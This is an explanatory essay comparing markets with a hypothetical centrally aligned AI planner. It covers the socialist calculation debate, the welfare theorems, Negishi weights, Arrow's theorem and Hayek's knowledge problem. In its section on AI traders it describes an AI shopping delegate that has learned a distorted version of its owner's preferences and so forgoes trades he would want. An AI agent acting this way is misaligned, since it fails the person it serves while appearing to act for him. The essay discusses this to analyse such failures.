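# Markets and centrally aligned AI as ways of serving human preferences

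## The two systems and the terms of the comparison

Markets and centrally aligned artificial intelligence (AI) are two ways of deciding how a society uses its scarce resources, such as land, labour, machines and energy. In a market, owners decide what to do with their resources and trade them at prices. In the alternative, a single AI system, called an AI planner, has the authority to allocate the society's resources. The planner is centrally aligned if it aims at what the people it serves prefer or value. Markets exist in some form almost everywhere, but nobody has built an AI planner. Economists have nevertheless argued since 1920 over whether a central authority could do what markets do. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue what people want, have asked for about two decades what would happen if one very capable system came to be in charge.

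### Who decides what

A price is the amount of money a buyer gives up for one unit of something. Prices also give the rate of exchange between goods. If a loaf of bread costs 2 and a litre of milk costs 1, buying the loaf means going without two litres of milk. People in a market consider these rates in most of their decisions. Households choose what to buy and how much to work, firms choose what to make and how, and investors choose which projects to fund, but nobody chooses the total amount of bread produced. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a comment from the Dutch pension investor APG, describes how the same applies to new ideas, with millions of companies, investors and consumers deciding independently which experiments deserve more resources and which to abandon.

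Economists describe the state in which all these decisions fit together as a competitive equilibrium. Suppose that at a price of p the buyers in a town want 100 − 10p cartloads of firewood a month, and the sellers offer 10p. At a price of 3, buyers want 70 cartloads and sellers bring 30, so many buyers go home with nothing and sellers find that they can charge more. At a price of 8, sellers bring 80 and can sell only 20. The two quantities agree at a price of 5, with 50 cartloads sold. In a whole economy this has to hold for every good at once, and the goods hang together, since dear firewood sends people to coal. A competitive equilibrium is then a list of prices, one for each good, and a set of trades that meet three conditions:

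- each person buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford at these prices;
- each firm follows its most profitable plan at these prices;
- for every good, supply equals demand.

Everyone takes prices as given because nobody is large enough to move them alone. Under conditions described in the next section, such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. A Pareto efficient allocation may still be unfair. Many allocations are Pareto efficient, and the one a market reaches depends on who owned what at the start. Law, inheritance and taxes determine that ownership before trading begins.

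An AI planner would take over decisions about production, but it is less obvious what it would leave to individuals. The best early description concerns human planners. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) supposed that the community owns all the means of production and directs them through a special body, which gives each citizen coupons for consumption goods. Citizens can still trade these goods; for example, a beer drinker can swap his soft drinks for a teetotaller's beer. If one cigar trades for five cigarettes but the office distributing them counts it as three, the office cheats everyone who receives cigarettes instead of cigars. But nobody buys or sells production goods such as steel mills, so these goods have no money prices.

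An AI planner has the same range of options. It could assign people their meals and jobs, or it could run the mines and factories and let people spend an income as they like. In either case, someone must first give it authority and a goal. Mises treated how the planning body would express the communal will as a secondary question, but for alignment researchers it is nearly the whole problem.

### Aligned with whom

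Calling an AI planner "aligned" is vague unless we specify whom it is aligned with. Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment in *Aligned with Whom*. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are the costs and benefits that fall on people who are not party to a decision or trade.

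One of their examples is a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. Engagement rises, and so does political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed because he stated his goal too narrowly. If he notices and changes nothing, the same software is doing what its operator wants, and social alignment has failed.

Direct alignment can fail at three points. The operator has to work out what she wants and then convey it to the system, and the system has to turn the goal into suitable actions. Social alignment has the same difficulties, but the first is much worse because the wants belong to a whole population. Korinek and Balwit describe a limiting case, *ideal social alignment*, which assumes that society has a complete ranking of all the choices the system could face, and that society itself creates, operates and fully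 controls the system. They call this a benchmark that is unattainable in practice. People disagree, and no general method turns many people's rankings into one consistent ranking without letting a single person dictate it.

Their working definition therefore requires less. Suppose nearly everyone ranks A above both B and C, but opinion is split between B and C. A socially aligned system must not choose B or C when A is available, but the definition doesn't specify how it should choose between B and C. The definition settles fewer choices as the group grows from a town to a nation to humanity, because larger groups agree on less.

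Those gaps may be tolerable for most AI systems, but they are more of a problem for a planner. A system with authority over a country's steel has to allocate it even when citizens disagree about where it should go. A perfectly unselfish operator would not remove the difficulty, since, as Korinek and Balwit point out, an altruist becomes a dictator as soon as his idea of what society prefers differs from what it actually prefers. They also note that people who disagree about outcomes may still agree that AI systems and their operators should be free to make their own choices, for instance in how to design a new product or compete in a market. Citizens under a planner might want the same freedom for themselves, and a planner that took that wish seriously would presumably return some decisions to them.

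"Centrally aligned" means socially aligned in this partial sense, counting everyone under the planner's authority. An AI planner that faithfully served a ruling party or the company that built it would be frightening, but it would not be centrally aligned, because it would have only direct alignment.

### From Mises to the singleton

The economic side of the question dates from around the First World War. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that the equilibrium of a socialist economy, like that of a market, could be written as a system of simultaneous equations when Mises objected in 1920 that planners would have no way to calculate. He argued that a lone farmer can weigh pasture against hunting in his head, but choosing between using a watercourse for electricity and expanding a coal mine involves long chains of production and requires a common unit. Money prices supply that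 unit, but production goods that nobody trades have no money prices.

In the 1930s the socialists Abba Lerner and Oskar Lange replied with the mathematics economists used to describe markets. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins had maintained that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations at once. Lange answered that a planning board didn't need to solve them. It could announce arbitrary prices, then raise each price where demand exceeded supply and lower it where supply exceeded demand. In the firewood town the board would announce 3, see a shortage of 40 cartloads, try 4, see a shortage of 20, and arrive at 5. Lange later conceded that he had simply assumed that such a process settles down.

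In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that if someone already had all the relevant information, the problem of finding the best use of resources would be "purely one of logic". But nobody ever has all of it, he argued, because it is scattered among the people who use it.

Lange returned to the subject at the end of his life in *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967 after his death. In a line people still quote, he wrote that an electronic computer would solve the equations in less than a second. But elsewhere in the essay he allowed that some economic processes are too complex for any computer, and that computed forecasts of consumer demand have to be confirmed by the actual working of the market. His strongest claim for the computer was about planning long-term investment, which he thought markets had never been able to handle.

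Soviet and Chilean projects to plan economies by computer achieved little. According to *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), the collapse of communism then discredited central planning for over a generation, though the hopes behind it survived.

Meanwhile, the idea of a single decision-maker had reappeared in work that owed little to Lange. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *singleton* to a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A world government or an AI system could be one. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several powers coexist. In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom argued that the first project to build a far-superhuman AI might gain enough of a lead to form a singleton. Others doubted that there would be one winner. The economist Robin Hanson had argued against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008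 that progress would stay spread over many competing projects. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described a future of many specialised AI services instead of one all-purpose agent.

A singleton is different from an AI planner, though the two are easily confused. An AI system that planned the economy of one country among many would be a planner but not a singleton. An AI singleton might enforce a few rules and leave nearly all production to trade.

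### The argument in 2026

The calculation debate has come back because computers now do things that neither side foresaw. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicting that big data would let planners find the market's invisible hand and so "finally achieve a planned economy". Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, economists at George Mason University, replied in 2023 that this repeated Lange's proposal and mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation. The preprint *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* describes a growing literature claiming that technology has made Hayek's problem obsolete, and argues against that view.

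In his *Financial Times* column in 2026, Martin Sandbu suggested that AI may undermine the strongest argument against central planning, which was that no planner could gather enough information. A hostile blog post, Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, quotes his boldest claim, that AI might go beyond price information "altogether" by predicting who wants or can produce what, and at what cost, better than prices could summarise it. The post objects that an AI planner could not learn from market transactions because they would no longer take place once it was in charge. APG replied that much of the relevant information does not exist until entrepreneurs have tried something and failed or succeeded. Boboc, in *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning*, also raised doubts about the amount of calculation required.

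Boettke had made the general case a few months before. In *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère respond to Ma and the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer. They argue that prices are outputs of trading, so a planner cannot use them as ready-made inputs. They are answering somewhat different claims, since in the passage they quote, Farmer promises better forecasts of financial crashes and climate policies, which is much less than a planned economy.

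These replies lean towards the free market. Boettke and Giguère wrote for a free-market institute in Montreal, and Boboc works for a similar one in London, the Institute of Economic Affairs. That does not make them wrong, but their replies don't mention that socialist economists such as Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell have defended computer planning in detail since the 1990s. The exchange over Sandbu's column is also almost entirely about whether an AI planner could find out what people want, with little on whether it would try to or who would make sure that it did.

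### A fair comparison

Much of the disagreement persists because each side compares its own system in theory with the other system in practice. Each system can be considered in ideal or real form, which gives four cases.

| | Market | AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Every good that anyone cares about has a price, buyers know what they are getting, nobody can move a price alone, and deals cost nothing to make. Trade ends in a competitive equilibrium. | The system knows what everyone wants and what every resource can do, calculates at no cost, and follows a complete ranking of social choices. Nobody can capture it or deceive it. |
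| Real | Monopolies, fraud, slumps, pollution without a price and very unequal wealth, inside states that tax, regulate and redistribute. | No example exists. A real one would probably have patchy data, an imperfect statement of its goal, citizens who shade their reports, and controllers with interests of their own. |

The economist Harold Demsetz named the error of comparing one system as it is with an ideal version of the other. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), he criticised Kenneth Arrow's argument that markets invest too little in invention. Arrow had measured markets against an optimum, found that they fell short, and looked to government to make up the difference. Demsetz called this the "nirvana" approach, and it is now usually called the nirvana fallacy. To judge whether another real institution would come closer to the ideal, one has to compare the two real institutions, because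 a gap between one of them and the ideal is not evidence that the other would do better.

Both camps in the planning debate commit the fallacy. Conversable Economist summarises the socialist case of the 1930s as the argument that planners could at least reproduce the market's outcome and might improve on it, so planning could never do worse. This compares a planner who makes no mistakes with a market that makes many. The reverse error is to compare the textbook equilibrium, where every market clears, with the queues in Soviet shops.

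Comparing an ideal market with an ideal AI planner is fair but settles little. With complete information and unlimited computing power, the planner could reproduce the outcome of any competitive equilibrium, leaving only the question of which outcome it should choose. Demsetz's rule is to compare real systems instead, but no real AI planner of this kind exists. Applied too strictly, the rule would block every new institution, since none has a record. The reasonable approach is to work out what an imperfect AI planner would look like from what people already know about its parts, and compare it with markets and their known faults.

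A fair comparison also has to give both systems the same technology, so a superhuman AI planner should be compared with a market whose firms use advanced AI too. Boettke and Giguère expect firms to use AI for logistics, inventories and market analysis, and many already do. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the market of the near future contains many AI systems, each with direct alignment to its own operator if all goes well. Any social alignment the market achieves has to come largely from laws and norms. With an AI planner, social alignment has to come from that one system's goal and from whoever can correct it.

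The evidence is indirect for markets as well. Every large market economy has a government that enforces contracts and pays for schools and roads, and most of these governments also soften recessions, so the economy's record reflects both markets and government. Soviet planning is evidence about human officials who worked with poor data under political pressure, and it applies to an AI planner to the extent that the same causes would recur. Streetwise Professor treats the failures of communism as definitive, which goes too far when the planner is an AI.

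The same post also describes a closer parallel, the regional operators of American electricity grids. They feed offers and bids into an optimisation program that decides which power stations run, in some places every five minutes. The post likens them to the market socialism of Lange and Lerner, but the power companies own their plants and set their own offers, so the grids are evidence about central calculation under private ownership.

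## What a market maximises and what an AI planner would maximise

An ideal market and an ideal AI planner each maximise a score, given the available resources. The two scores differ in how much weight they give each person. The economist Takashi Negishi worked out the market's score in 1960, after others had proved the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, two results about when markets are efficient. An economy with two people and two goods shows how these results fit together.

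Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 loaves of bread and 10 cloths between them. Ana owns all the loaves and 8 of the cloths, and Ben owns the other 2 cloths. They have the same tastes, and each has the utility

½ ln(bread) + ½ ln(cloth),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms rise more and more slowly, so a second loaf matters less than the first. People with this utility spend half their wealth on each good whatever the prices. Since there is as much bread as cloth, supply equals demand only if a loaf and a cloth cost the same, say 1 each. Ana's property is then worth 18 and Ben's is worth 2. Ana swaps one loaf for one cloth and ends up with 9 of each, and Ben ends up with 1 of each. (With only two traders, Ana could probably hold out for a better price, so it helps to imagine a million Anas and a million Bens.)

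### The two welfare theorems

According to the first theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under four conditions:

- markets are complete, meaning that everything people care about has a price, including goods for delivery next year or only if it rains;
- everyone takes prices as given;
- there are no externalities, so each person's welfare depends only on their own consumption;
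- people are never satiated, meaning that close to any bundle of goods there is another that they would like slightly better.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) gives the proof step by step. Suppose another feasible allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must receive a bundle that costs more than her budget at the equilibrium prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else must receive a bundle that costs at least their budget. If someone's new bundle cost less, then by non-satiation he could have afforded a slightly better one, which he would have chosen over what he bought. In total, the new allocation is therefore worth more than the old one at the equilibrium prices. But firms already choose the most valuable production plans at those prices, so the economy cannot supply anything worth more.

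Everything Ana and Ben own is worth 20. Helping Ben without hurting Ana would mean giving him a bundle worth more than 2 and her one worth at least 18, which comes to more than 20 in total.

The result can fail if its conditions are not met. If Ana wanted no more than 5 loaves and 5 cloths, she might still keep 9 of each. Giving her surplus to Ben would help him without making her worse off, so the equilibrium would be inefficient. The proof does not involve fairness.

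The second theorem is that any Pareto efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium if somebody first redistributes what people own. A government that wanted Ana and Ben to have 5 loaves and 5 cloths each could give Ana's 8 cloths to Ben. Ana would then own 10 loaves and Ben 10 cloths, with each holding worth 10. They would swap 5 loaves for 5 cloths to reach the equal split, without the government having to know how much bread either of them wanted.

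This theorem also requires convexity. For consumers, this means that someone who likes two bundles equally well likes a mixture of them at least as much. For firms, it rules out economies of scale. If each unit gets cheaper as output grows, there may be no price at which a profit-seeking firm would choose the efficient output. Software, for example, is expensive to write and almost free to copy. Efficiency requires that everyone who has any use for a program gets a copy, so its price must be near zero. At that price, its maker cannot recover the cost of writing it.

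### Why wealth becomes weight

Many allocations are Pareto efficient, and a market reaches one of them. *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1960) showed that this allocation maximises a particular social welfare function, a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility they would get from one more unit of money.

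In the example, someone with wealth m buys m/2 of each good and has utility ln(m/2), so another unit of money adds 1/m to their utility, which is 1/18 for Ana and 1/2 for Ben. The weights are the inverses, 18 and 2, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to sum to 1. Ana's utility gets nine times the weight of Ben's because an extra unit of money adds only one ninth as much to it. A planner who weighted them equally would split the goods equally.

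| | Market outcome (9 of each good for Ana, 1 for Ben) | Equal split (5 of each good for both) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 2.20 | 1.61 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1.61 |
| Sum with equal weights | 2.20 | 3.22 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.98 | 1.61 |

Nobody in a market chooses these weights or even knows them. Negishi used them to prove that an equilibrium exists. His procedure starts with any set of weights and finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum. Solving this problem also gives a price for each good. At those prices, some people can't afford their bundles and others have money left over, so the procedure lowers the weights of the first group and raises the weights of the second. With equal starting weights, Ana and Ben would each get a bundle worth 10. Ana has 18 to spend and Ben has 2, so her weight has to rise and his has to fall. Negishi proved that some set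 of weights balances every budget at once, and that with those weights the planner's solution is also a market equilibrium.

In this example the weights equal the two people's shares of wealth. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) traces the general result to a 1959 paper by Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale and a 1961 paper by Eisenberg alone. Together these papers showed that, for a broad family of tastes, the equilibrium maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, weighted by their budgets. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, call the principle "one dollar one vote". They add that this inequality comes from what people already own, not from trade, through which people find improvements that everyone involved will accept.

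The economists William Nordhaus and Zili Yang deliberately used the market's weights in a model of climate policy in 1996. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains that without these weights, maximising the world's total utility would require large transfers from rich regions to poor ones, regardless of climate change. The weights remove the case for these transfers, since moving money between regions never raises the weighted total. In the example, a small extra portion adds nine times as much to Ben's utility as to Ana's, but her weight is nine times his, so the two effects cancel.

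Stanton (2010) objected that these weights freeze the existing distribution of income, and that few users of the models know they are there. In her view, the resulting policies would be optimal only in a world where global redistribution is impossible. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* replied that they would not be optimal even then, because a government that could not redistribute income ought still to count a gain in utility equally whoever receives it, for instance when deciding where to build a sea wall. This seems right, and it applies to an AI planner too. A planner that learned what people want from how much they pay would adopt the market's weights unless its designers corrected for wealth.

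However, whether the rich count for more depends on how one measures utility. Suppose we replace the logarithmic formula with the square root of bread times cloth. Ana and Ben would make exactly the same purchases as before, since both formulas rank all bundles in the same order. But utility would now rise in proportion to wealth, so an extra coin would add the same amount for both of them, and Negishi's weights would be equal. The market outcome and the equal split would both score 10. So we cannot tell from market data alone that the equal split is better. We would also need some reason to think that bread matters more to a person who has little of it.

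### Where a planner's weights would come from

An AI planner would need welfare weights, the numbers by which it multiplies each person's utility before adding the utilities together. The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person and the planner rank risky prospects by expected utility and that they all agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is. Then the planner's score must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

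Some philosophers and economists reject the premises. In 1967 Peter Diamond pointed out that a planner with one indivisible good and two equally deserving claimants would see no advantage in tossing a coin over giving the good to the first claimant, although most people think the coin toss is fairer. Even if one accepts the theorem, it does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Multiplying Ana's utility by ten changes none of her choices, but it makes her count ten times as much in the sum.

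One response is to put everyone on the same scale, for example by setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Argenziano and Gilboa give two reasons against this. First, when two people share a loaf and only one of them dislikes risk, the planner may give that person less. If her utility is the square root of her share and the other person is indifferent to risk, she gets only a quarter of the loaf, yet her caution about gambles seems a poor reason to give her less bread. Second, a common scale treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. In their example, two professors want the same parking space, and one of them uses a wheelchair. Nearly everyone thinks the space matters more to him, but the common scale doesn't reflect this.

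They prefer Francis Edgeworth's 1881 proposal to use the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit of utility. According to Weber's law in psychology, the smallest change people notice is proportional to what is already there, which gives some support to the logarithm. If Ana and Ben both notice a change of 10 per cent, Ana loses about 6 noticeable steps by going from 9 to 5 of each good, and Ben gains about 17 by going from 1 to 5, so the equal split gives a clearly higher total utility.

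The measure also has odd consequences. It favours giving the better of two bottles of wine to a connoisseur, who can taste the difference because she has had so much good wine before. Argenziano and Gilboa accept that this seems unfair, and think the answer lies in how tastes develop over time. They suggest that a government could use rough indicators such as age and health, more or less as existing welfare states do, rather than measure everybody's perception.

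Another approach weights each person by what they bring to the economy. Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2018) use three axioms to define such weights and show that they equal Negishi's in an ideal market economy. A planner that rewarded people for their initial property in this way would therefore reproduce the market outcome, including its inequality.

It might seem better to avoid comparing utilities and let people vote. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 limits what this can achieve. Suppose a rule takes everyone's rankings of three or more options and produces one ranking for society. Arrow showed that, if it always gives a consistent ranking, the rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

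- it works for every combination of individual rankings;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society;
- society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose a planner can build a hospital, a railway or housing, but has steel for only one. One citizen prefers the hospital, then the railway, then housing. A second prefers the railway, then housing, then the hospital, and a third prefers housing, then the hospital, then the railway. Two of the three prefer the hospital to the railway, two prefer the railway to housing, and two prefer housing to the hospital, so whatever the planner builds, a majority would rather have something else.

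Arrow's theorem does not apply to a weighted sum of utilities, because the sum includes how strongly people feel and how one person's feelings compare with another's, which rankings leave out. It does not apply to a market either, because a market produces one allocation from the existing pattern of ownership without ranking the alternatives.

This problem already comes up in AI alignment on a small scale. Developers train many language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, usually pooling comparisons from people who disagree. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that the standard method then behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. A Borda count violates Arrow's third condition, so adding an option can change the order of the others. It also ignores how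 strongly people feel, so sixty people who slightly prefer one answer outvote forty who care passionately about the other. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should choose such rules deliberately, with help from social choice theory. The choice affects the tone and content of a chatbot's answers, and in an AI planner it would affect who gets resources such as steel.

### When people disagree about the facts

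Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, dropped this assumption. He considered two parties, perhaps nations, who jointly build a machine to act for them but have different beliefs about the world, and asked which policies are Pareto efficient when each party judges them by its own initial beliefs.

Critch proved that a machine following such a policy uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and that it multiplies each party's weight by the probability the party had assigned to what the machine observes. The party that predicted better therefore gains influence over what the machine does. If the parties share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

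Suppose a planner gives Ana and Ben equal weight and will divide the bread and cloth tomorrow, after seeing the weather. Ana thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 and Ben thinks it is 0.2. If it rains, Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. With logarithmic utility the planner divides the goods in the same ratio, so Ana gets 8 of each and Ben gets 2. If it stays dry, Ben gets 8 and Ana gets 2. Given their own beliefs, each expects a utility of 1.80 from this arrangement, against 1.61 from a guaranteed equal split. In effect they have made a bet that the planner settles. They would have made the same bet themselves if they had equal wealth and a market where they could buy bread and cloth for delivery only if it rains.

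No fixed weights can replace this. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob leave a robot to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27. Critch found that with any pair of fixed weights, at least one of Alice and Bob expects 20 or less.

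It is less clear that a planner should settle such bets. Ana and Ben both like the deal only because they disagree about the odds, so at least one of them must be wrong. Whatever the weather, the sum of their utilities afterwards is 2.77, well below the 3.22 of an equal split. A planner might refuse the bet if it aimed for people's lives to actually turn out well, but would accept it if it deferred to their judgement. People could also lose much more than bread. If a planner followed Critch's rule for decades, those whose predictions kept failing would end up with hardly any say in its decisions.

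Critch leaves the starting weights to bargaining. He notes that a machine serving only one of the parties would also be Pareto efficient, and that each party will compare any deal with what it could get on its own. Negotiated weights would reflect bargaining power, much as the market's weights reflect wealth.

### Could a perfect planner do better?

Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) defends markets under democratic government as the best institutions for the far future. One of their arguments uses the welfare theorems against AI planning. They assume that innovation has run out, that the problem of gathering information has been solved, and that a superintelligent AI planner sincerely wants to maximise social welfare. Even then, they argue, the planner "could not, even in principle, produce a better outcome" than a market, because markets are efficient and lump-sum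 transfers can produce whatever distribution of wealth people want. At best the planner might reach the same outcome at lower cost, but they expect the costs of using markets to have fallen too.

This combines two claims. The weaker is that the outcome of an ideal market is already Pareto efficient, which is the first theorem. The stronger is that the planner could not do better at all. Without transfers, the stronger claim is false if everyone counts equally, since the equal split then scores 3.22 and the market outcome 2.20. The stronger claim therefore depends on the second theorem and all its conditions, and the transfers may have to be very large, as when Ana had to give up 8 of her 18 units of wealth.

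Goldstein and Salib are right within the theorems' assumptions, but under those assumptions an all-knowing planner could do as well as the market. They admit that the assumptions hold perfectly nowhere. They discuss monopoly, externalities, transaction costs and the neglect of people in the distant future, and argue that democratic governments can deal with these. They do not discuss economies of scale in this argument, although a perfect planner could pay for a useful program and give everyone a copy. A government could do the same with a subsidy, but it would then have to do a planner's job of deciding which programs are worth writing.

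Lump-sum transfers are a bigger problem. A tax is lump-sum if nothing the taxpayer does can change the amount, and hardly any real taxes are like that. Suppose Ana could earn 20 in an hour and values an hour at home at 15. If she works, the economy gains 5. A 40 per cent tax on earnings would leave her with 12, so she would stay at home and the government would collect nothing. A fixed bill of 8 would not affect her decision, because she would owe it either way. But the government can set that bill fairly only if it knows that Ana could earn 20. If it judges by what she earned last year, she has a reason to earn less, and the bill becomes a tax on earnings. James Mirrlees built the modern theory of income tax in 1971 on the premise that governments can observe what people earn but not what they could earn.

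Goldstein and Salib can reply that their thought experiment solves the problem of information for everyone. But then the office that sets the transfers must know each person's abilities and, to choose a good distribution, how much each person gains from wealth. An office that knew this much and could reassign property would already be doing much of an AI planner's work, leaving the rest to trade. In realistic conditions the government has to use taxes that discourage work, and the theorems no longer show that the result can't be improved. They don't show that a real AI planner would improve it either, since the planner would have to find out the same things about people who may prefer to hide them. Goldstein and Salib also say that policy cannot rest on the assumption of a perfect AI overlord, which is a much better reason to doubt AI planning than the argument from the theorems.

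### When the AI systems are traders too

In the classical theorems, people choose and benefit, and machines are tools. That will no longer be accurate if AI systems shop, negotiate and run firms. Perrier therefore restates the first theorem for an economy in which an AI system can be a tool, a delegate that chooses for somebody else, an agent that counts because it makes its own economic decisions, or a welfare subject that counts because, for instance, it is conscious. Perrier does not claim that any current system is conscious.

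The old proof still holds if every new influence on welfare has a price or is governed by a rule. Perrier gives three cases in which markets clear but the proof fails. An AI delegate may pursue a slightly wrong version of its owner's wishes. A firm may use AI to change what its customers want. And AI-generated certificates may become so convincing that genuine and fake goods sell at the same price.

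Ana and Ben can illustrate the first case. Suppose an AI agent shops for Ben and has learned from noisy feedback to spend three quarters of his money on cloth, when he would want to spend half. If cloth costs 1, supply and demand now balance with bread at 0.9. Ana ends up with about 9.4 loaves and 8.5 cloths, and Ben with about 0.6 loaves and 1.5 cloths. At the margin, Ben would give up to 2.7 cloths per loaf, and Ana would accept anything above 0.9. Both could gain from another trade, but Ben's agent will not make it.

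Perrier's theorem offers little reassurance about such cases. For delegates, it assumes that any gap between the agent's goal and the owner's is corrected so that the agent picks something the owner would have picked, and making that correction is the hard part. The theorem is more useful as a checklist for finding out why a market full of AI systems is not serving people, which is partly how Perrier presents it.

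Perrier (2026), a companion paper in *Post-AGI Economies* whose subtitle mentions superposition, does the same for the second theorem. It lists seven conditions that the standard argument needs when some traders are superintelligent. They include convexity, a settled rule about which systems count, protection for rights that money cannot replace, no manipulation of people's preferences between the transfers and the trading, and rules for systems that rewrite or copy themselves. Another condition concerns AI systems whose preferences change so much with context that no single ranking describes them, which Perrier offers as a hypothesis about future systems. The seven conditions are requirements of one method of proof, so an economy that violates them might still reach a good allocation in some other way.

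Copying would cause trouble for both a market and an AI planner. Suppose an AI system with Ana's tastes counts as a person and copies itself until there are eight of it. A planner that weights everyone equally would then give each of the ten claimants one loaf and one cloth, leaving Ana and Ben together with a fifth of everything. In a market, the eight copies would get nothing if they owned and earned nothing, however much they may matter. A government could correct this with a transfer, but it would first have to decide whether the copies are eight people or one. Any payment per copy would also be a reason to make more copies, so it would no longer be lump-sum. Goldstein and Salib expect AI systems to join the economy as actors in their own right. In that economy, it would be much harder to settle the distribution first and leave the rest to trade.

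## How each system learns what people know and want

In the example, we already knew Ana's and Ben's tastes and that there were 10 loaves. In a real economy, somebody has to find out what people want and what each field and machine can do, and the answers change from week to week. Hayek thought that markets did this better than any central authority could, and most arguments about AI planning still go back to his reasons.

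### What a user of tin needs to know

Hayek separates two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he grants that well-chosen experts might have the best of it. But people also rely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. This knowledge matters because circumstances keep changing. If they stayed the same, a planner could work out one good plan and keep to it.

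The people on the spot have this knowledge, but they also need to know something about the rest of the economy. Hayek's example is tin. Suppose five factories each buy 10 tonnes a month at 20 a kilo, and each would stop buying if the price rose above a certain limit.

| Factory | Highest price it would pay for a kilo of tin |
|---|---|
| Cannery (could switch to glass jars) | 24 |
| Maker of pewter mugs | 27 |
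| Maker of bearings | 35 |
| Maker of solder | 40 |
| Glassworks | 50 |

A mine closes and the supply of tin falls from 50 tonnes to 30. Buyers bid the price up to somewhere between 27 and 35, say 30, where only three of them are left. The two that drop out, the cannery and the mug maker, are the buyers that lose least by going without tin, measured in money. Each factory needs to know only its own limit and the new price, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The cannery then buys more glass jars, the price of jars rises, and other users of jars adjust without hearing about the mine.

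To get the same result by issuing orders, a planner would have to collect all five limits, which nobody has written down. The cannery's limit depends on how many of its machines can fill jars, whether its customers mind jars, and what jars cost, which in turn depends on who else is switching. Hayek adds that official statistics would not help, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. A figure for the nation's total use of tin would not show the difference between the cannery and the solder maker.

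Hayek concludes that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who would then need prices or something like them. He also thinks that even a single mind with all the data would assign each scarce resource a number and consult it, because it could not rethink the whole economy after every small change. So his argument is stronger against a planner that issues detailed orders than against one that announces prices, as Lange proposed.

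Hayek probably understates how much the cause of a tin shortage matters. A cannery can ignore the cause when buying this month's tin. But before buying jar-filling machines that will last fifteen years, its managers want to know whether the miners are on strike or the ore has run out. Futures prices for tin would help, but few goods have futures markets, and those markets rarely reach fifteen years ahead. Managers therefore read the trade news as well as watching prices. A planner that knew why tin was scarce would have an advantage in such decisions.

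### Dispersed, tacit and undiscovered knowledge

Writers on AI planning often conflate three claims: that knowledge is dispersed, that it is tacit, and that some of it does not exist yet. The limits in the tin example are dispersed knowledge. Each manager could write down a number, but the difficulty is collecting thousands of them while they are still correct.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a client asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and the contrast with earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues if a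 planner asked her to. Hayek (2002) argues in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of his 1968 lecture, that much of people's skill lies in noticing certain opportunities. They could not report this skill to a government agency, and they only know where to look once prices show them what others want.

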